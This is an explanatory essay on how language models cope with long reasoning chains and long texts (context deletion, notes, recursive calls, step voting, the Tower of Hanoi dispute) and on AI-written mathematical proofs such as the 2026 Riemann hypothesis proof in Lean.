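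Luo, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Context Limits*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called TIM to divide a problem into subtasks and write a conclusion for each. When a group of subtasks is complete, the system can delete the work on them from the key-value cache and keep only the conclusion of the larger task they belonged to. It keeps up to two recent groups in case the model still needs them. After a deletion, it recomputes the cache for the text that followed the deleted part, so the model can reuse the freed positions and write beyond its usual output limit.

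On six tests, the cache never held more than about half as many tokens as the model wrote, and deletion had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy went from 69.6% to 69.0% on the mathematics test MATH500 and from 40.0% to 46.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, a gain of only two problems out of 30. In the example, the condition on *x* survives if it is part of a conclusion that the system keeps, but not if it appeared only in the steps leading to another result.

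In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that interrupts a model after every 5,000 tokens of reasoning and marks passages for deletion. They included a deletion in the training examples only if the model did at least as well without the passage in eight new attempts. The average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on six difficult tests rose by 3.9, 4.8 and 1.3 points, and the models wrote 12 to 26% fewer tokens.

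The training seems to matter. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the deletions for the smallest model without such training, the gain was 1.3 points instead of 3.9. Gemini often deleted useful clues, which the model then had to work out again. Two simpler methods, which delete tokens that get little attention, lowered accuracy and made the model repeat itself in loops.

The largest effect was on very long attempts at questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. When reasoning ran past 80,000 tokens, the standard Qwen3-235B got nothing right, while the version with deletion got about half right. Some of that improvement may come simply from a second attempt at questions where the first had gone badly.

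Delethink, a method Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) present in *The Markovian Thinker*, cuts more drastically. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system deletes everything except the question, about a hundred tokens from the start of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens. Each later chunk has room for 4,000 new tokens, so five chunks can make a chain of 24,000. To retain the condition on *x* until step 250, the model would have to keep restating it before it dropped out of the last 4,000 tokens.

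A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or surpassed one that could attend to its whole chain of 24,000 tokens. Because the window never grows, computation increases in proportion to the length of the chain instead of the square of its length. For chains averaging 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

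Larger models can work in chunks to some extent without any special training. Aghajohari and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did so on science questions, programming, competition mathematics and crosswords. Perhaps models already restate what they need often enough for this to work, at least on problems that don't depend on many scattered facts.

*MemAgent* (2025) applies a similar idea to reading. The model has a window of 8,000 tokens and learns to update a fixed-length memory as it reads a long text. After training on texts of 60,000 tokens, it could handle texts of up to 3.5 million. Delethink and MemAgent both have constant memory, in Cui and colleagues' terms, but still do well on these tests.

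### Notes and searchable records

Notes avoid the losses that accumulate when a model summarizes its context repeatedly. Each summary becomes input to the next, but a line that the model saved to a file at step 50 stays as it was written.

OpenAI introduced a combination of notes and search with GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows, including messages and tool results that aren't in the notes. OpenAI says it added this because each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. The feature was experimental at launch in September, and the announcement includes no comparison of results with and without it.

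Anthropic tested how much notes help models play the card game Slay the Spire. Access to files that persist through the game improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gives only these ratios, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The comparison suggests that the value of notes depends on the model that writes and reads them.

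Keeping a complete record doesn't help if the model never reads it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. Scores didn't improve for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Perhaps the agents could already find most of what they needed in their working files.

At step 250, the model has a reason to search, because dividing by *x* is allowed only if *x* is not zero. Nothing prompts it to search for other lost information. For example, an agent about to go online has no particular reason to check whether an earlier message prohibited it.

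### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a model plays compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one designed for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The OpenAI setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

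| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is large at every level of effort, so it doesn't come from comparing a run at maximum effort with one at high effort. It doesn't isolate the value of memory, because the model had some memory in both setups and several things changed at once.

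OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

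When its reasoning was kept, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game again before every move, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The standard setup limits what OpenAI's models can remember, and it is also unfamiliar to them because OpenAI trains them with their reasoning retained and their history compacted.

In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the OpenAI setup still scored 61.5 points higher. Unless Astra still reasons privately at that setting, compaction or some other difference between the setups must account for much of the gap. Outsiders can't check this because the preserved state is hidden.

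Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure comes from the standard setup. In that setup, Astra scores 62.7%. To measure the effect of memory on Astra, ARC Prize would need one run that only keeps the reasoning and another that only adds compaction.

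## Splitting a long argument into parts

Compaction and notes let one model continue after its window fills up. Another way to handle a long argument is to divide the work among many calls to a model, each with its own window, so that no window fills up. This works well when the parts depend on each other only through a few short statements.

The simplest method is chunking, in which a model reads each piece of a text in a separate call and another call combines the answers. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner to write the instructions, workers to read one chunk each, and a manager to merge their reports.

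Whether the split works depends heavily on what each worker is told to report. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, split into the chunks (3, 8, 9) and (4, 5, 7). If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 8 and 5, but the right answer is 4. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 4 and 5 and can find the right answer.

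Xu and colleagues attribute losses to the split itself, the workers and the manager. Each preserves a fraction of the ideal score, and multiplying the three fractions gives the fraction the whole system achieves. If the split preserves 95%, the workers 90% and the manager 90%, the system achieves about 77% of the ideal score.

One study tested models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunking made little difference to looking up a single value. It helped with finding a number by its rank, answering questions and summarising, and small models working in chunks often beat a stronger model that read everything at once. But it failed on a task about characters in long scripts, where the clues were spread over many chunks. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens had mixed effects and helped little overall. Chunking helped largely because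 those models handled long texts badly, so it probably helps newer models less.

### Joining the parts with exact statements

Mathematicians split proofs into lemmas, smaller results that the main proof can use without repeating their proofs. The earlier proof that *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24 splits into two lemmas. One reader checks the statements about even numbers and returns "if *p* is odd, (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) is a multiple of 8". Another checks the statements about 3 and returns "if *p* is not a multiple of 3, (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) is a multiple of 3". A third reader needs only these two results, along with the premise about *p* and the algebra, to reach the conclusion.

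The lines the readers return have to be exact. If the first reader returned only that the product is even, the third could conclude only that it is a multiple of 6, which doesn't establish that it is a multiple of 24. If the first reader left out the condition that *p* is odd, the lemma would be false, because for *p* = 2 the product is 3.

The narrow argument of 300 steps also splits easily. We can cut it after steps 100 and 200, and each new reader needs only the last three statements before the cut. In the wide argument, forty readers can each check one run and return one constraint. The last reader then has about 1,200 tokens to read instead of 9,000, but the argument is just as wide, because that reader still has to combine all forty constraints.

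Splitting a text among readers can hide contradictions between its parts. Suppose a 200-page proof shows on page 12 that every solution of an equation is at most 10. On page 190, it takes a solution greater than 12 and derives the main theorem from it. No such solution exists, so the proof fails. A reader given only pages 1 to 20 correctly finds that the bound holds, and a reader given only pages 181 to 200 correctly finds that the theorem follows from the chosen solution, so neither notices the mistake.

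Two readers who check different parts of a proof can miss a contradiction between the parts. If the first reports "the solutions are bounded" and the second reports "the theorem follows", whoever combines the reports has no reason to object. The contradiction would be obvious if they reported "every solution is at most 10" and "this part uses a solution greater than 12". But the first reader would have to know that this bound, out of hundreds of statements, is the one to pass on.

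Having a model read every pair of chunks together would catch this mistake. A million tokens in 100 chunks make 4,950 pairs, or 99 million tokens of reading, which would cost about $790 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. Reading in pairs would still miss some contradictions. Suppose three chunks contain one claim each: that A happened before B, B before C, and C before A. Any two of these claims are consistent, so the contradiction appears only when all three chunks are read together, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three chunks out of 100.

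### Recursive Language Models

A planner that fixes the chunks in advance has to predict what each part will need. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model split the text itself, so it can look at the text first and change its approach as it goes. The system keeps the text as data in a running Python program. The model writes code to inspect the text, and that code can also call a language model.

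Suppose the text consists of 10,000 hotel reviews and the question is whether most of them are positive.

1. The system stores the reviews in a variable. It gives the model the question, the length of the text, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for accessing the rest.
2. The model writes code to print a few reviews and see how the text is laid out.
3. It writes a loop that separates the reviews and calls a language model on each one to ask whether it is positive.
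4. The code counts the answers in another variable. Only a short extract of anything it prints enters the model's window.
5. The model stores its answer in a variable called Final, and the system returns it.

Each call handles one review and Python counts the results, so no model has to judge the majority in one step. A few lines of code can start thousands of calls, whereas a model that wrote out every request would soon reach its output limit. The code can also assemble the final answer from pieces, so the answer can be longer than that limit.

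The main model's window can still fill up, though slowly. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) limits printed output to 20,000 characters per block of code, or roughly 5,000 tokens. GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens therefore leaves room for about fifty turns of maximum length, and each turn can start any number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. The questions in CodeQA are about collections of program files, which range from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs has only 32,000 tokens, but its answers depend on nearly every pair of entries.

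The table gives scores, with the average cost per question in brackets. With zero levels of calls, the model can use code but can't call another model. With two or more levels, the models it calls can also write code and call other models.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
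| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

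On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code. The recursive system scored 88.0 without making any recursive calls, and OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent with the text in a file, scored higher than every recursive version. The recursive system costs little to run on this benchmark because it leaves much of the text unread. Reading all of it once with GPT-5-mini would cost between $1.50 and $2.75.

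The calls matter more when the answer depends on the whole text. OOLONG-Pairs takes up an eighth of GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost zero on it. Three levels of calls raised the score to 76.0. GPT-5 failed because it couldn't combine so many pairs, a problem that code avoids by going through them one at a time.

OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs 20, so differences of a few points mean little. Compaction was at a disadvantage because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries. More levels don't always help. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and the calls added more.

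Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on long reasoning, which is closer to following an argument. In LongCoT-mini, each problem consists of smaller problems that depend on each other's answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
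| Recursive | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints on how to split | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive system did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics and computer science, but with hints it did better in every subject. Finding a good way to split the problem was evidently much of the difficulty.

### Recursion and teams since then

An attempt to reproduce the results shows that splitting can hurt a model that already handles the text well. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested two open models on 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG texts of up to 65,536 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from zero to 42.1% with one level, but it scored zero alone at least partly because it wrote answers it had found as long explanations instead of in the expected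 format.

On the easy task of finding one planted item, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 100% to 85% with one level of calls and 70% with two, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one case, the task was to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text. The system answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. This may be because a call received the question without the passage.

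The instructions for a subtask can leave things out, as a report can. Luo and colleagues' model deletes its work on finished subtasks. They give it access to the original question and the retained conclusions during each subtask because the instructions alone might not contain everything it needs.

Other systems delegate to whole agents with their own files and tools. In Lumer and Paul (2026), *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, a parent agent writes a program that starts many such agents in parallel. On OOLONG questions with up to 4 million tokens of text, this scored 81.36% with GPT-5, against 71.75% for OpenAI's Codex agent with the same model. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026), a fresh model takes over as coordinator between rounds and receives saved results. With GPT-5-mini, this raised accuracy on a version of OOLONG from 14% to 38%. The average cost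 across four tests was about 32 cents per question.

A team of agents can also work without a coordinator if all its members read and write a shared record. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) found this less reliable than a recursive language model on OOLONG, where labels can be counted exactly with code but not with notes in ordinary language. The recursive system's bottleneck is its single coordinator, which has to reconcile every answer.

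Training helps models delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents that call copies of themselves. These agents had 8,000-token windows and recovered most of the performance of agents trained with 40,000-token windows. For a while during training, the main agent filled its own window by printing the entire input into it.

In theory, the number of levels of calls strongly affects which problems a system can solve. When one call makes another, the first waits, and the model sees only the text of the newest call, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes. A thousand waiting calls with a million tokens each would store a billion tokens, though the model never sees more than a million at once. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of levels, such a system can solve only the problems that a system with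 summaries can. If the number of levels can grow with the problem, it can solve far harder ones. The experiments above used at most three levels, although their Python variables gave them extra storage.

### How small errors add up

Splitting an argument into more steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

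*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success as ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. The model can complete 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that hardly shows in a test of single steps can therefore let the model complete an argument ten times as long with the same chance of success.

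They tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

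Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

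Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For ordinary models, removing the history reduced it. Splitting an argument therefore has an advantage regardless of the window's size, because a new call starts with a clean window that leaves out the earlier mistakes, except for any carried over in the running total.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025. Adding up numbers, as in the earlier scorekeeping test, is easier than a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

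### Voting on each step

Checking each step can make a long chain much more reliable. If a checker catches nine errors out of ten and the model corrects them, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 10,000. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%.

Another method is to have several calls do the same step and vote. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

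1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The table applies this formula to an accuracy of 99.9% per call.

| Lead required | Errors per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Chance of 1,000,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in a thousand | 37% | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting on single steps achieves reliability with little computation. Voting on longer pieces takes much more, because answers count towards the same total only if they match exactly. At 99% accuracy per step, a piece of 1,000 steps is completely right about once in 23,000 attempts. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained only a little from majority voting on whole answers.

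All of this assumes the calls make their mistakes independently. Suppose every call makes the same mistake at one step in a thousand, on average. No number of votes can correct it, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps falls back to 37%. Voting lowers accuracy at a step where most calls are wrong. If a call is right 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%.

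Calls are especially likely to share an error when it comes from text they all receive. In the earlier example, a summary left out the fact that *x* might be zero in one of two cases. A hundred calls that read this summary could all divide by *x*, and a checker that reads the same summary also lacks that fact.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 20 need 1,048,575.

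In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that accuracy fell almost to zero on larger puzzles, at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

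Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, arguing that the models had hit output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available would be enough for only 12 discs. Some models stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The reply also pointed out that the Apple group had included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing.

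Lawsen later said the reply was meant as satire, as quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), but its point about River Crossing was correct. The success with programs shows that a model can completely describe a very long solution without holding its moves in memory or writing them out, because the computer that runs the program keeps track of the discs.

But output limits can't explain the whole collapse. A revised version of the reply concedes that the collapse came well before the models ran out of tokens, and suggests that the models stopped early on their own. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves with 8 discs and about 100 with 10. They dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They had deliberately ruled out programs to test whether the models could carry out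 the steps themselves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether output length explained the failures. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages of a few moves, each starting from the position where the last had ended. No stage needed a long answer, but the model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a record did worse, and struggled with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution, so splitting the work and sharing a record were not enough without a reliable way to make progress.

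The River Crossing results show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The model solved puzzles with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for each move and labelled the discs in random order, so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. The decline in accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors, which supports that explanation over a collapse of reasoning.

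In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs without a wrong move. The solution takes just over a million moves. Listing them would take about ten million tokens, ten times the largest context windows of today's leading models. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and proposed the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes, so each move took at least three calls and the whole solution at least three million.

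They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Errors were not fully independent, because more steps than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. One step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of these shared errors.

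The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an extreme case of a narrow argument. With 20 discs and three pegs, there are 3²⁰ possible positions, so recording one takes 32 bits. Given the strategy, the next call needs only the current position and the previous move. The result shows that an argument can be a million steps long without requiring a large working memory, as long as each step ends with a short, complete record of the current state. It is not evidence that the same is true of wide arguments.

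Meyerson and colleagues also relied on a known procedure, which they included in every prompt. If the procedure had been wrong, all the calls would have gone wrong together, and voting would not have corrected them. They distinguish carrying out a plan from the insight needed to find one, and at this scale they tested only carrying out a plan. In a small experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but multiplication, unlike proving a new theorem, also has a well-known procedure.

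## AI-written proofs and the people who read them

Proving a new theorem is a much harder test for a model than solving the Tower of Hanoi. In 2026, models proved hundreds of new theorems. The longest of these proofs is many times the length of a context window, and nobody fully understands it yet.

### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems that specialists had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the correctness of answers to such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In May, another OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

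In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to write up the solutions, and the manuscript came to 249 pages, according to Quartz (2026). That is about $8 a page, not counting the cost of writing up the results and translating them into Lean, the language of a proof assistant.

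On October 6, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly in a single prompt each, and had solved or made progress on 372 of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the rest, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain mistakes.

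Twenty days later, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, from 1991, is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at the moment of sharpest focus. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, attributes the breakthrough to a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The model found the proof on October 18, and the Lean version was ready a day later. As recently as 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a single textbook page took days or even weeks.

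On the same day, OpenAI published a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The strong version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the strong version is false too. Keles and colleagues, Alman and Song, and Alman and Yu all relied on the strong version when they argued that attention, or any design able to do certain tasks, needs roughly quadratic time. Those limits may still hold, because the matching problems behind them could be hard for other reasons, but the theorems no longer give grounds for believing that they do.

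The third announcement that day was about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of elementary particles. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the written proof has 1,147 pages, and OpenAI kept it private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The model had finished it on September 9, but OpenAI waited for the Lean version, which took until October 16, because of the work's "length and complexity", an explanation quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. The post also mentions a rival proof by Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman that exists only as tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

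When the physicists released the Lean code, Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes existence only in a weak sense that the rules of the Millennium Prize for this problem explicitly exclude. Checking the code can't settle that objection. Somebody has to read the theorem and compare it with the prize problem.

Readers can also study a different argument from the one the computer checked. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, came with a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

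In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean code covers one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude since October 6, and they reached the proof on November 16. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If all the non-trivial zeros lie on one particular line, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

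Alpöge published Lean code instead of a paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by then. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes, and another took 28 minutes.

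*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components in four layers and also summarizes it in three stages.

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, valid throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there are no such zeros.
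3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested chaining about √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is one million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the construction produces objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and these two properties conflict. In the simplest case, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000.

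At this level, the argument depends on only two intermediate statements, and Lean has confirmed that together they imply the hypothesis. A reader who accepts both has little left to follow, but accepting them is the hard part.

Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge first said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. It also quotes Alpöge describing the code as "full of garbage obviously". Within five days of the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to produce two much shorter versions, one of them meant to be readable. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes both, along with an explanation that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo produced with help from three AI systems. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on all of this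 work.

| Version | Length | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | complete and checked |
| Sernau's readable Lean code | about 300,000 lines | complete and checked |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | about 76,000 lines | complete and checked |
| Explanation by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | largely AI-written, no full human review |
| Explanation by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | largely AI-written, no full human review |
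| Rubinstein's explanation | 265 pages | some intermediate results still unproved |
| Holtz's derivation | short | main arithmetic bound left unproved |

The first version was more than 200 times as long as it had to be, so its length is a poor measure of how complicated the argument is. But no complete version is yet both short and written for people. The two shortest explanations are the only ones with gaps, and the bound that Holtz leaves out belongs to the difficult first stage.

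### Memory no longer limits the length of a proof

Alpöge's code comes to about 174 million tokens if each line averages ten tokens, which is probably too low, and would fill 174 context windows of a million tokens each. Claude was evidently able to produce it despite the limited window, though Anthropic hasn't published how many agents or tokens the work took.

A similar project suggests how models can write so much. The startup Axiom Math used a fleet of agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, from roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company imposed a loose hierarchy and the agents found tasks for themselves that they could do in parallel. Alpöge's files average 99 lines. To use a result from another file, an agent needs only its exact statement, and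 Lean rejects the step if a condition is missing. For example, a Lean proof that divides by *x* and needs *x* to be nonzero won't compile without that fact, which a summary could omit without anyone noticing.

We can't tell from these proofs how much a model can combine in a single step, because nobody has measured their width. The October model made publishable progress on fewer than a tenth of its 4,000 problems. Its lack of progress on the rest could be due to memory, missing ideas or the three hours it usually got.

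Some of the advantage over human mathematicians does seem to come from memory, but of the kind stored in the network's weights. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the mental capacity to put together". Thomas Bloom, one of the nine who checked the Erdős result, also credited the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

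### How much a reader can hold

The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that adults can hold only about four items in mind at once when they have no chance to rehearse or group them.

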